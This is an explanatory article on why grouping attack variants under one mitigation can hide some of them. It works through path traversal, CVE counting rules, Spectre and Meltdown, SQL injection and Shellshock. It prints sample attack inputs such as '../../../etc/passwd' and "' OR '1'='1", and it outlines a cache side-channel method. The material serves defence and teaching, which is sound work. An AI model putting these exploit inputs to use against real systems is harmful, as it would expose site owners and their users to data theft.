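# Grouping attack variants under one mitigation, and when the grouping hides a variant

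## Variants, classes, mitigations and coverage

Computer security teams usually group similar attacks into one class and rely on a single defence, such as a patch or a filter, for the whole class. They do this for ordinary software, processors and, more recently, AI language models. Grouping saves a lot of work when the defence stops every attack in the class. If the defence misses one, the team's records still list that attack as dealt with, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

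Whether a particular grouping is safe turns on a handful of terms that practitioners use loosely. One example is enough to separate them.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose a social networking site keeps each user's profile as a file in `/users/cwe/profiles`. When a visitor asks for "alice", the program adds that name to the end of the folder's path without checking it, and the server sends back the file it finds there. In a file path, `..` means "the folder above", so a request for `../../../etc/passwd` leads up three folders to the top of the disk and then to the system's password file. Engineers call this path traversal. The example comes from *CWE-22*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue of software and hardware mistakes that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

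A **weakness** is a general kind of mistake, here building a file path from outside input without restricting where the path can lead. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A **vulnerability** is an exploitable flaw in a specific product, here the unchecked name on this site's profile page. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) similarly require that a particular product contain at least one weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program issues CVE IDs, the public identifiers the industry uses to refer to individual vulnerabilities, and its main test for whether two vulnerabilities are distinct is whether someone could fix one without fixing the other. The same code in a program that only its owner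 can run, on files the owner may already read, has the weakness but is not a vulnerability, because an attacker gains nothing from it.

Some sources don't distinguish between a weakness and a vulnerability. One definition under *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, is a weakness that could be exploited. This is usually harmless, but the distinction matters here because one weakness can appear as thousands of separate vulnerabilities, and a defence that removes one may not remove the others.

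An **exploit** makes use of a vulnerability. *Exploit*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE, describes it as code, data or a sequence of commands, and notes that the word also covers the act of using it. On the profile page, the exploit is one line of text, `../../../etc/passwd`.

A **variant** is an attack that resembles a known one but differs in its trigger, path, target or input. For example, a visitor can try a variant of the attack above by typing a complete address such as `/etc/passwd`, without `..`. MITRE calls this absolute path traversal and lists it separately from relative path traversal, which uses `..`.

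The word "variant" also has related meanings. GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes "variant analysis" as using a known vulnerability as a seed to find similar problems in code. Microsoft (2018) used the same approach. Its engineers found the root cause of a flaw, wrote database queries for code patterns "semantically similar" to it, and stored the queries so that security teams could run them again. In both cases the variants are further flaws in code, each of which may allow several attacks. In the CWE, by contrast, a "variant weakness" is just a narrowly described weakness, tied to a particular language or technology.

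Stone (2022), writing for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, uses "variant" to mean a vulnerability closely related to one already disclosed. By her count, 25% of the 0-days that defenders detected and disclosed as exploited in 2020 were variants. (A 0-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix.) What a fix leaves open therefore matters in practice, because a good part of the flaws attackers use are closely related to ones already reported.

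Variants are easy to overlook because a vulnerability report often describes only one route to the faulty code. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* warns that other routes may exist. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, has also found the same flaw in several products where a developer who worked on all of them had copied the code from one to another. An engineer who fixes only what the report describes will miss any other routes to the flaw and any copies of it in other products.

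An **attack class** is a set of variants that someone has chosen to treat together. Variants can be grouped by cause, effect, target or remedy, and each choice produces different sets. The CWE sorts weaknesses by kind of mistake, at levels that run from very abstract "pillars" through "class" and "base" to "variant". Path traversal is a base-level entry, below a class-level entry for names that a program resolves incorrectly and above the entries for relative and absolute path traversal. (In MITRE's vocabulary, "class" refers only to a level of abstraction and is unrelated to defences.) A team that sorted by effect would group path traversal with every other way of reading the password file, including logging in with an administrator's stolen password, which involves no faulty path. Both schemes have their uses, but showing that one defence will stop every member of a class takes a separate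 argument about how the attacks work.

CERT/CC follows the US Department of Defense in separating remediation, which eliminates the vulnerability, from mitigation, which reduces its impact while the vulnerability stays in place. Remediation is what most people mean by a **fix**. On the profile page, a fix changes the program so that it never opens a file outside the folder. A **mitigation** in the narrow sense might be an application firewall, a device or program in front of the site that rejects suspicious requests. MITRE suggests one for cases where the code belongs to a third party and the site's owner can't change it. It rates the firewall's effectiveness "moderate", since it may not cover every input and attackers may find malformed requests that get past it. Running the site under an account with few privileges is also a mitigation, because the attack still escapes the folder but can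 read less.

In everyday use, "mitigation" covers both true fixes and stopgaps, and MITRE lists code changes and firewalls together under "Potential Mitigations". This wider sense is convenient for discussing groups of attacks. A **shared mitigation** is one defence, of either kind, that a team relies on to stop every member of an attack class.

### When a grouping is sound

The relation between a class and its defence needs only elementary set notation. Let V be the set of variants that a team has grouped together. Let m be the mitigation it relies on, and let B(m) be the set of variants that m stops as actually deployed. B(m) is the **coverage** of m. The grouping is sound for m when

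V ⊆ B(m),

that is, when every variant in the class is also in the coverage. A **hidden variant** is a member of V that lies outside B(m): the team has recorded it as covered, and it works. A single one makes the grouping unsound. A filter that stops 99 variants out of 100 may be well worth having, but the grouping has still failed for the hundredth, which is the one an attacker will use once he finds it.

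Whether a grouping is sound depends on the mitigation m, so the same four attacks can form a sound group under one mitigation but not under another. Suppose the profile site now runs on a system that accepts both `/` and `\` as folder separators, and it joins the folder and the requested name with a library function that drops the folder if the name is already a complete path. The attacker wants `keys.txt`, which is one level above the profiles.

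The site's owner considers two mitigations. "Resolve, then check" finds the file the request finally points to and refuses the request unless that file is inside the profiles folder. "Strip" deletes every `../` from the request and opens the file at the remaining path.

| Invented variant | Request | Resolve, then check | Strip `../` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain climb | `../keys.txt` | stopped | stopped |
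| Detour through a subfolder | `old/../../keys.txt` | stopped | stopped |
| Backslash climb | `..\keys.txt` | stopped | works |
| Complete path | `/users/cwe/keys.txt` | stopped | works |

Under "resolve, then check", the four variants form one sound class, because each succeeds only by reaching a file outside the folder, and the check tests for that. Under "strip", they form two classes. The plain climb and the detour both depend on the characters that the filter deletes. The backslash climb and the complete path contain no `../`, so they need a separate defence, perhaps a rule that refuses any name that contains a backslash or starts with a slash. If the owner installs the filter and writes "path traversal: covered" in the log, those two are hidden variants. Yet all four have the same cause, effect and target, and MITRE would file them all under CWE-22.

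The words "as actually deployed" matter in the definition of B(m) because coverage depends on how and where a program applies the mitigation. "Resolve, then check" covers all four variants only if the program performs the steps in that order. In another of MITRE's examples, a program accepts any path that begins with `/safe_dir/` and checks this before resolving the path, so `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes and the program deletes a file outside `/safe_dir/`. Browsers may also send characters in encoded form, and MITRE advises programmers to decode input before they check it and never to decode it twice, since a second decoding can bring back dangerous characters after the check. Coverage is also smaller if the check guards the profile page but not the page that serves thumbnails.

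Coverage can also lapse. The vendor completely patched the flaw at the centre of Stone's article when it was first reported in 2013, but in 2022 the flaw was back and attackers were exploiting it as a 0-day. A grouping that relied on the 2013 patch was sound at first but later became unsound, even though nobody had changed the class.

Adding a second mitigation can reduce coverage. Two mitigations together often stop everything that either one stops, so that their joint coverage is at least B(m₁) ∪ B(m₂), but this is not guaranteed. Suppose the owner runs the resolving check first and then the stripping filter, and a visitor requests `.../...//keys.txt`. The path contains no `..` step, only folders named `...`, so the check lets it through. The filter then deletes two occurrences of `../`, and the remaining characters form `../keys.txt`, which leads outside the folder. The check alone would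 have kept the visitor inside. MITRE gives this string as a warning about filters that turn harmless data into dangerous data.

The notation has two limits. First, it treats an attack as either stopped or not, which suits a path check. For a defence that stops an attack on most attempts but not all, someone must first decide what success rate is enough. Second, V may be a list or a description, and these need different evidence. If V is the four rows of the table, an afternoon of testing settles whether the grouping is sound. If V is "all path traversal", it includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and successful tests cannot prove that B(m) contains them. Only a reason why m must stop every such attack could prove it.

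### Three errors

A class is **drawn too wide** when the team files attacks under a mitigation that could not stop them. The owner who lists complete-path requests under a filter for `../` has made this mistake. The filter works as described, so better testing of its code would not reveal the problem. The remedy is to take those attacks out of V and find another defence for them.

A **mitigation narrower than its label** is a different failure. The class may be sensible, and the defence as described would stop every member, but the implementation misses some. MITRE gives the example of a filter meant to remove `../` from a request. The programmer left out the one-letter option for replacing every occurrence, so the filter removes only the first. The request `../../../etc/passwd` loses one of its three `../` sequences, and the remaining two are enough to reach the password file from `/home/user/`.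 The fix is to repair m so that B(m) grows to match the label.

Experienced teams can also miss a variant when they fix a flaw. In October 2021 the Apache HTTP Server project, which develops a widely used web server, released version 2.4.50 to fix a path traversal flaw. Eissing (2021) then announced for the project, in *CVE-2021-42013*, that the fix was insufficient. An attacker could still map web addresses to files outside the directories configured by the server's "Alias-like" settings, and the request would succeed if the usual default rule denying access to those files was missing. If scripts were also enabled for the aliased paths, the attacker might be able to run code on the machine. Anyone who had installed 2.4.50 and marked the flaw as fixed therefore had an incorrect record, through no fault of their own.

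Both errors leave a member of V outside B(m), and it is often unclear from an incident report which one occurred. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the defence would have stopped the attack if it had worked as its makers described. If so, the fault is in the defence; otherwise it is in the grouping.

**Needless splitting** is the opposite error. A team writes a separate ticket and patch for each variant, although one defence it already has stops them all. Splitting a sound class never creates a hidden variant under the same mitigation, since every subset of V is inside B(m) if V is. But it adds work, and sometimes new faults, because each extra patch is more code. If the owner has "resolve, then check" in place and then adds a rule against backslashes, another against leading slashes and a stripping filter, the two rules add no protection, and the filter, placed last, reopens the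 hole.

### A short primer on processors

Some of the best-documented hidden variants are attacks on processors, where the relevant steps take place out of the programmer's sight.

A processor spends much of its time waiting for memory, because fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, long enough to run many instructions. When a program reaches a branch, a point where its next step depends on a value that may not have arrived yet, the processor uses **branch prediction** to keep working. Its circuits record how earlier branches went, and it continues along the most likely path. For a simple "if", the processor predicts whether the program will jump, but for an indirect branch, whose destination the program computes as it runs, it has to predict the destination.

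The processor saves time if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the processor discards the results and starts again from the branch. This discarded work is called **transient execution**. The processor restores every value that the program can read directly, but the transient instructions may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and that data stays there.

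An attacker can detect this by timing memory reads. Data in the cache arrives in a few cycles and data from main memory takes far longer, so the read time reveals whether something has used that data recently. A **side channel** is any measurable by-product of a computation, such as this timing difference, from which an observer can infer information that the computation was supposed to keep private. A typical attack sets aside 256 widely spaced slots in memory, one for each possible value of a byte, and makes sure none is in the cache. Transient instructions then read a secret byte and access the slot with that number. The processor discards the results of those instructions, but the slot stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read from each slot, and the number of the fastest slot is the secret byte.

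Such secrets are worth stealing because of the boundary between user programs and the **kernel**, the core of the operating system, which can reach all of the machine's memory. Ordinary programs run with fewer rights and must use system calls to have the kernel open files or send data. The processor enforces the boundary using a map of memory for each program, which marks the parts reserved for the kernel. For years, operating systems commonly left the kernel's memory in every program's map, because this made system calls faster and the marks were supposed to keep programs out.

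Manufacturers can use a **microcode update** to alter some of a chip's behaviour after it has shipped, though they can't change its circuits. Microcode is low-level control code inside the processor, and the computer loads the updated version at start-up. An update can change how certain instructions work or give the operating system new controls, for example over branch prediction. Where an update isn't enough, the defence has to come from operating system changes, recompiled programs or the next generation of chips.

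**Spectre**, disclosed in January 2018, is a family of attacks that manipulate the processor's predictions so that a victim program transiently executes instructions that a correct run would have skipped. Those instructions read secrets that the victim has permission to read, and they leave a trace in the cache that the attacker can measure.

**Meltdown**, disclosed at the same time, let an ordinary program read kernel memory because affected processors passed forbidden data to later instructions before enforcing the permission check. The attacking program performs the forbidden read itself, without having to mislead a victim into doing it, and recovers the data from the cache after the processor discards the read.

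Meltdown and Spectre are naturally discussed together because both rely on transient execution and both can leak data through the cache. Operating system makers responded to Meltdown by removing nearly all kernel memory from the memory map that user programs run with, so the forbidden read has nothing to fetch. This change does not protect against a Spectre attack that makes a program leak its own memory.

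## Counting vulnerabilities by whether they can be fixed separately

A team that tracks its patches by CVE ID relies on groupings made by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). One ID may cover a single faulty line or a dozen bugs, and marking the ID as fixed marks them all as fixed. Many CNAs are software makers, and the CVE Program authorises each CNA to assign IDs for a stated range of products. From 2001, the rules grouped bugs mainly by type. They changed after a 2016 proposal, and CNAs now ask whether a developer could fix each bug without fixing the others.

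### Grouping by type

The idea of counting by fix is as old as the CVE Program. Its draft rules (CVE Program, 1999) told analysts to treat vulnerabilities as one if the same checkbox on a configuration screen would fix them all. For the first couple of years, though, the staff tried to give every vulnerability its own ID. MITRE's Christey (2013) recalled in *CVE abstraction choices and the Linux kernel* that they gave up because they often couldn't tell from a report how many bugs there were, and details that came out two weeks later could change the number. The type-based rules settled in early 2001. According to MITRE's *CVE Content Decisions Overview*, their advantage was that the count depended less on how much information was available.

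Under MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), analysts gave two bugs in the same software package separate IDs if they were of different types or if one affected a version that the other did not. Otherwise the bugs shared an ID, even if they involved different program files or inputs. One record therefore covers buffer overflows (writing more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold) in six functions of a chat program, and another covers eleven inputs to a single search page. MITRE (2002) listed the individual bugs in such a record when it knew them, but some sources reported only "multiple buffer overflows".

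MITRE acknowledged that other counts were just as reasonable. In one of its examples, a program has two buffer overflows in version 1.0 and a third in version 2.0. Each version also has one SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert database commands into the program's input. MITRE's rules gave four IDs, but an analyst could also assign one for the whole report, two by splitting on type or on version, three by splitting on the input affected, or five by counting every bug.

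These rules depended little on how the bugs would be fixed. For example, MITRE (2014) told CNAs to give a single ID to two SQL injection flaws in different programs of one product, even though each flaw had its own patch. The split by version did keep some variants separate, however. If a vendor blocked `../` in version 2.0 and an attacker then got through with `....//`, the new variant received its own ID because it affected a version that the old one did not.

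"Type" also proved hard to define. Replying to a complaint that about twenty information leaks in the Linux kernel had been given one ID, Christey defended merging in general. System administrators often care only about installing one update, while open-source developers want an ID for every bug, and the CVE Program served both by working at a level in between. But he conceded that an information leak is a consequence of a bug, not a type of bug. The twenty leaks had therefore been grouped by effect, and a closer look would probably split them. He suggested dividing them by kernel subsystem, which would have produced about eleven IDs.

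### The 2016 proposal

The change came from *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (HSSEDI) wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security. The main aim was to number vulnerabilities faster, because the programme could not keep pace with researchers' disclosures.

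HSSEDI gave two reasons for abandoning type. People define it by cause, by impact or by method of attack, and the security community had never agreed on one definition. Working out the type also takes extensive research, which many of those involved were unwilling to do. (The CVE team's own rule of thumb was to spend five minutes looking for each missing piece of information.)

HSSEDI used buffer overflows to show how the old approach had become outdated. When the rules were new, it argued, putting many overflows under one ID seemed natural because the developer had made a single conceptual mistake in never considering that input might be too long or invalid. By 2016 engineers were more likely to see an overflow as one link in a chain of errors, or as the final result of some unrelated coding mistake, so two overflows might share only their end result.

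HSSEDI proposed instead to give a vulnerability its own ID if a developer could fix it independently of the others. Vulnerabilities would share an ID if they could not be fixed separately, or if it was unclear whether they could. HSSEDI forecast that this would cut processing time by about 10 percent. It admitted that records might contain less technical detail, which would hurt administrators who start their research from the CVE list.

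This is a fair argument about paperwork. The paper does not examine whether the new groups would match what a single patch covers, although the word "fixable" may suggest that they would.

By January 2018, the test was the first step in the decision tree of MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, which included a clarification. The test is whether a code fix *could* remove only the bug at hand, regardless of whether the vendor fixes the bugs one at a time or all together.

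### The rules in force

The current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. They use "MUST" for obligations, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for optional actions. Most of the rules on counting are recommendations. The table shows how many IDs the CVE Program calls for in each situation.

| What the CNA finds | IDs | Rule | Effect on a group of variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer could fix each flaw without fixing the other | One each | 4.1.9, 4.2.11 | The group splits, and each part has its own record |
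| The flaws depend on each other | One | 4.1.10, 4.2.15 | The group stays together |
| The CNA can't tell whether the flaws are separately fixable | One | 4.2.12 | The group stays together, perhaps wrongly |
| Several products share the faulty code | One | 4.2.13 | One record spans several products |
| Several products have the flaw without sharing code, or the CNA can't tell | Several | 4.2.13 | The group splits by product |
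| Products rely on another product's functions or specification, and no secure way to use it exists | One | 4.2.14 | One record covers the faulty design |
| A secure way to use it exists, or the CNA can't tell | One for each known vulnerable implementation | 4.2.14 | The group splits by implementation |

The CVE Program illustrates mutual dependence with a buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflow happens first. In an integer overflow, a calculation produces a number too large for its storage, and the program continues with a wrong value, such as the amount of memory to reserve. Rule 4.1.10 recommends treating the two conditions as one vulnerability, and rule 4.2.15 forbids a second ID when the dependence is complete.

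Some of the other rules affect groups less directly. Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs to vulnerabilities and not to fixes, whether or not a fix exists, so five separate flaws keep five IDs even if one update repairs them all. Rule 4.2.3 bars a CNA from deciding on the type of technology alone, so it can't refuse an ID merely because the product is an AI system or a cloud service. If a CNA has made a good-faith effort and still can't decide whether something is a vulnerability, rule 4.4.3 advises it to err on the side of assigning an ID, so that people at least have a name for the problem. Rule 4.2.12 favours a single ID when the doubt is about how many vulnerabilities there are.

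Rule 4.1.6 concerns defences known to be imperfect, such as detection tools. A CNA should not count a bypass of one as a vulnerability unless the defence's technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Suppose the owner of the profile site puts an application firewall in front of the program instead of repairing it, and a backslash request gets through. The program's flaw keeps its ID, but the bypass will usually not receive one. If a team relies on this kind of mitigation, a hidden variant may never appear in the CVE list.

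### Three invented reports

Suppose the profile page belongs to a forum program that many sites run.

Suppose a researcher reports that a program's profile page and thumbnail page both return files from outside their folders. Each page has its own code for opening files, and neither checks the path. The vendor fixes both in a single edit by switching them to a new function that resolves and checks paths. The CNA should still assign two IDs, because a developer could have fixed either page alone. Under the 2014 guidance, the two bugs would have shared an ID because they are of the same type and affect the same versions. The newer counting rule helps anyone who maintains a modified copy of the program. If they fix only the profile page, the ID for the thumbnail page stays open on their list.

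Another researcher shows that the profile page returns `keys.txt` for both `../keys.txt` and the complete path `/users/cwe/keys.txt`. Both requests succeed because the page opens whatever file the path leads to. A check on the resolved path stops both, so it is natural to count them as one vulnerability with one ID.

The vendor responds to that second report with version 2.0, which deletes `../` and refuses names that begin with a slash. The fix is incomplete because `..\keys.txt` still works on servers that accept backslashes. Under Rule 4.2.8, the CNA decides whether to treat the remaining hole as a new vulnerability and whether to give it a new ID or use the existing one.

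If the CNA assigns a new ID, a site that has installed version 2.0 sees a new open item. If the CNA reuses the old ID, it should update the record, but the site has already closed its ticket and may not look again. Under the firmer 2014 guidance, new variants that survived a fix typically received their own IDs, as did old flaws that came back in a later version. For returning flaws, MITRE reasoned that users had probably already patched and moved on, so a new ID would act as a "signal" that they had something else to do. The same reasoning applies to incomplete fixes. The Apache project issued a new ID in 2021 when its first repair proved insufficient, but the current rules would also have allowed it to keep the old one.

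### Which fix does the test assume?

The CNA counted the report with two triggers as one vulnerability only because it imagined the fix as a check on the resolved path. If it had imagined a filter that deletes `../`, the request with a complete path would still have worked, and the two requests would have looked like separate problems with separate fixes.

The notation from the profile example makes the difficulty precise. With B(f) as the coverage of a fix f, two variants x and y are independently fixable if somebody could write an f that stops one of them but not the other, for example with

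x ∈ B(f) and y ∉ B(f).

Read literally, the test counts almost any two variants as separate vulnerabilities, since a developer can always write a rule that rejects one exact request and nothing else. The CNA can merge variants only if it restricts itself to a set F of fixes it considers reasonable. It then assigns two variants one ID when no fix in F stops one without the other. The rules do not define F. If F contains only deep fixes, which act on a step that all the variants share, the variants get one ID. Each shallow fix added to F can split the group further.

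A single ID therefore doesn't guarantee that a patch for x also stops y. Any fix in F that stops x also stops y, but the vendor may ship a shallower fix that the CNA didn't consider. Customers will then mark the ID as fixed while y still works. The CNA is often the vendor, so the people counting the vulnerabilities can ask the people writing the patch. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the CNA may have to assign an ID before anyone has written a fix.

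*The CVE program's new rules* (2024), by Semgrep, an outside company that sells code-scanning tools, also calls the definition too vague to be useful in practice. It cites two flaws connected with HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange data. Rapid Reset received one ID for the protocol, although it affected many products. CONTINUATION Flood received dozens of IDs for individual products and none for the protocol. Neither flaw affected every use of HTTP/2, and no single fix removed either. Both cases predate the rules Semgrep was reviewing, so they can't show how CNAs apply the present text, but they do show how differently people can count two similar problems. Rule 4.2.14 still contains the distinction that Semgrep found unclear, which is whether "a secure way" of using a specification exists.

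The phrase "independently fixable" has more than one meaning. In its checklist for CNAs, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation uses it to mean that an issue can be fixed by a change in the affected product itself. That test helps decide whether an issue deserves an ID at all, but not whether two bugs should count as one.

### Doubt, judgment and later corrections

A CNA that is unsure whether two flaws can be fixed separately should assign one ID, but a CNA that is unsure whether two products share faulty code should assign several. When HSSEDI proposed the rule on shared code, it warned that wrongly splitting one flaw across products would lead users to spend time on vulnerabilities they had already dealt with. The default of assigning one ID can hide a variant, because if the CNA wrongly merges two flaws in one product, a team may repair one of them and close the record on both.

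There is a reasonable case for the difference. HSSEDI observed that vulnerabilities and their solutions tend to vary from product to product, and different vendors usually have to release their own updates anyway. Within a single product, one vendor controls the code and can fix both flaws in the same release. That is a reason to expect the vendor to find both flaws, but it gives customers no way to check whether the vendor did.

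The CVE Program's rules expect CNAs to use judgment in interpreting "Independently Fixable" and recommend that they consult others when a decision is unusual. The rules also recommend that CNAs explain how particular IDs relate to particular fixes where it would help. A CNA that gets the count wrong can split IDs under rule 4.5.3.9 or merge them under rule 4.5.3.8, in which case it must reject the redundant ones.

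The 2020 edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* described how to split an ID that covered several vulnerabilities. The vulnerability most commonly associated with the original ID kept it, and the others received new IDs. Notes in the old and new records referred to each other.

This reply addresses the charge of vagueness well, since no short definition could settle every case, but it is weaker for someone who has relied on a merged record. The record can be split only after somebody notices that the flaws were separate, and until then the closed ticket hides the missed flaw. Changes to the rules also don't apply to IDs that CNAs have already assigned, so the record that covers eleven inputs to one search page can appear alongside newer records that each cover a single bug. Anyone who compares numbers of CVE IDs across the years is therefore partly measuring changes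 in how people counted.

### Type as a label

CNAs no longer count vulnerabilities by type, but CVE records can still be grouped that way because each one must state the vulnerability's type or cause. The CVE Program recommends taking this from the Common Weakness Enumeration.

The CWE is better suited to the purpose because an analyst can use whichever of its levels the evidence supports. *CWE Relationships*, an independent guide from Risk Based Prioritization, advises against using pillars, the top level, because they are too general to describe a particular vulnerability. MITRE also groups entries that share a characteristic into "categories" to help people find them, but it does not regard the categories as weaknesses. A CVE ID has no such levels. In 2002 MITRE was considering a "dot notation" that would have built on its lists of the bugs inside merged records, but clearing the backlog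 was a higher priority.

IDs and CWE labels group flaws differently. The forum's profile and thumbnail flaws have separate IDs but the same label, while the integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow has one ID and can have two labels. A developer looking for every place their team makes a certain mistake should search by label, while an administrator checking which known flaws an update repairs needs the IDs. The administrator has to examine the fix itself to learn whether it stops every variant of a flaw.

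## When one mitigation does cover a whole class

An administrator who relies on one fix for a whole class of attacks needs a reason to think it will stop variants nobody has tried. The usual reason is that the fix prevents a **necessary step**, which is something every attack in the class must do to succeed. On the profile page, the necessary step was reaching a file outside the folder, and "resolve, then check" prevented that however the visitor wrote the request.

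### The argument in four premises

Let V again be the class and m the mitigation, and let s be the step that the attacks supposedly share. The case for relying on m alone has four premises:

1. Every known variant in V needs s.
2. m prevents s everywhere that s could occur.
3. Nothing makes s possible again between the point where m acts and the point where the attack would use it.
4. Variants in V that nobody has found yet will need s too.

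The first three put every known variant inside B(m), and the fourth extends this to the rest of V.

Working out how each attack succeeds provides evidence for the first premise. An engineer can then block s, change nothing else, and see whether all the known attacks fail. If any of them still works, the premise is false.

The second premise is about the system under attack. To establish it, someone has to find every place where s could happen, or design the system so that everything passes through a single point. The single point is better evidence because a list goes out of date as soon as a developer adds another page.

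To check the third premise, an engineer has to trace the input from the mitigation to where the program uses it. The stripping filter that ran after the path check broke this premise by turning a harmless request into `../keys.txt`. A later software release can also bring s back, as happened with the flaw its vendor patched in 2013, so engineers need to rerun the tests with each release.

The fourth premise needs an argument from how the system works, for example that a database can't carry out a command it has never parsed. Variants discovered later can add some support if the mitigation stops them without adjustment.

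A team can also make the first and fourth premises true by defining V as "all attacks that need s". This is legitimate, but the class may then be smaller than its name suggests. For example, someone who logs in to a database with a stolen password doesn't need to inject a command, so a defence against injected commands doesn't justify logging "database theft: covered".

### SQL injection

SQL is the language in which most programs query their databases. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, shows a Java program that looks up a customer's balance by gluing the customer's name onto the end of a query. With quotation marks added around the name, the vulnerable line is:

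```java
String query = "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '"
    + customerName + "'";
```

If the visitor enters `alice`, the query ends with `user_name = 'alice'` and the database returns one balance. If the visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the query ends with `user_name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second half of that condition is true for every row, so the database returns everyone's balance.

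Escaping stops the attack above by marking each quotation mark in the input so that the database reads it as part of the name. But suppose another page looks up accounts by number, and its query ends with `account_id = ` followed by whatever the visitor typed. Numbers need no quotation marks, so the visitor can enter `0 OR 1=1`, which contains nothing to escape. If the team has recorded SQL injection as covered by escaping, that record hides this variant.

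The parameterized form of the first query leaves a placeholder where the name should go:

```java
PreparedStatement query = connection.prepareStatement(
    "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?");
query.setString(1, customerName);
```

The database first parses the query with a question mark in place of the name, which fixes what the query does. It receives the name separately and only compares it with the names in the table. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the database looks up the balance of a customer with that exact name.

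Attackers can vary the input in many ways, for instance by adding comment marks, using unusual encodings or appending a second command. The developer doesn't need a list of these. They all depend on the database parsing some of the visitor's text as SQL, and with a placeholder it never does. This is a good argument for the fourth premise because it concerns what the database does with a value, whatever the value contains. (People often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, but a language model receives instructions and data as one text, so it has no equivalent of the placeholder.)

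The second and third premises are harder to satisfy. A placeholder can stand only for a value. *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements*, an engineering guide, explains that table and column names are part of the query's structure, which the database parses before it receives any values. A page that lets visitors choose which column to sort by therefore has to build that part of the query as text.

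Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a software security company, recommends rejecting any table name that contains a character outside a short permitted set. Its example requires a letter first and then allows only letters, digits and underscores. TechTarget's *How to prevent SQL injection with prepared statements* suggests having the visitor send an ID, which the program uses to pick a table from its own list. The list is safer because the character filter keeps a visitor from adding commands but could still let someone on a page for searching blog posts enter the name of the table that holds private messages.

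Queries assembled inside the database are another exception. Many databases can store procedures, which are small programs that run on the database itself. The web page may safely pass the visitor's text to a procedure as a value, but the procedure may then insert that text into a new query and run it. This repeats the step that the placeholder prevented, so the third premise fails. Manico's remedy, in *Query Parameterization Cheat Sheet*, is to use placeholders inside the procedure too and pass the values separately when it runs the query. OWASP accordingly recommends only "properly constructed" stored procedures.

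Some database drivers, including PHP's in certain configurations, only imitate parameterized queries. They escape the values, insert them into the query and send the database one complete string. The code looks the same in both cases, so a developer has to check the driver's settings to find out which defence is in place.

### Shellshock

Bash is a program that runs commands on Linux and other Unix-like systems. Other software often starts it in the background and passes it information in environment variables, which are named pieces of text. For example, a web server may put a visitor's cookie in the variable `HTTP_COOKIE`. The visitor can choose the variable's text but not its name.

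From 1989, bash also used environment variables to pass functions, which are named pieces of program, from one copy of itself to another. It parsed any variable whose text began with `() {` as a function. Wheeler (2014), in *Shellshock*, a detailed history of the incident, recounts that Stéphane Chazelas discovered on 12 September 2014 that bash also ran any commands that followed the function. Anyone could therefore run commands on many servers by putting them in a web request.

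When the flaw became public on 24 September, Chet Ramey, who maintains bash, released a patch that made bash stop at the end of the function. This blocked the reported attack, but bash still parsed every variable that began with `() {`, and nobody had designed its parser to withstand hostile text. About seven hours after the announcement, Tavis Ormandy of Google reported a parser bug that still worked on patched machines.

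Florian Weimer, who worked on security at Red Hat, had worried about this. He had privately suggested safer designs the day after Chazelas's report, but some of the people involved thought these might be unnecessary or break existing programs. On 25 September, less than a day after the public announcement, Weimer (2014) posted a patch in *Re: CVE-2014-6271*. It made bash look for functions only in variables whose names began with `BASH_FUNC_` and ended with `()`. Ramey adopted the idea two days later but used `%%` as the ending. According to the official patch notes, *bash42-050* (2014), the aim was to stop depending only on a variable's contents to decide whether it was a function.

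The official patches for bash 4.3 show what difference this made:

| Patch | Date in 2014 | What it fixed | Exposed to attackers once earlier patches were in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 September | Commands after a function (CVE-2014-6271) | Yes |
| 26 | 26 September | Ormandy's parser bug (CVE-2014-7169) | Yes |
| 27 | 27 September | Parsing of ordinary variables (no CVE ID) | Yes |
| 28 | 1 October | Two minor parser bugs (CVE-2014-7186 and CVE-2014-7187) | No |
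| 29 | 2 October | Use of uninitialized memory (CVE-2014-6277) | No |
| 30 | 5 October | Another way to inject commands (CVE-2014-6278) | No |

Patches 25 and 26 each fixed one way of exploiting bash's parser. Patch 27 fixed no parser bugs, but it stopped bash from parsing the variables that attackers could fill. An attacker can't exploit a parser bug without getting bash to parse their text, so patch 27 protected users from the bugs that Ramey fixed in the next three patches and from any that nobody had found.

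The last two bugs in the table are a fair test of that reasoning. Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, published the details six days after Weimer's message. He had found them with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures. It took a couple of hours on a single processor core and also found three of the four parser bugs and related flaws reported earlier. Both new bugs could let an attacker run commands on machines that had only the first two patches, but Weimer's change stopped them without any adjustment. Since a fuzzer found so many bugs in the parser so quickly, the parser probably contained more, and fixing them one at a time was a poor way to protect users.

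Weimer's change relies on attackers being unable to choose the names of environment variables, which is usually a safe assumption. Web servers build some variable names from request headers, but they put `HTTP_` in front, so those names can't begin with `BASH_FUNC_`. An attacker who could freely set both names and contents wouldn't need bash's parser. They could change `PATH`, the variable that tells the system where to look for programs, so that the system runs one of theirs.

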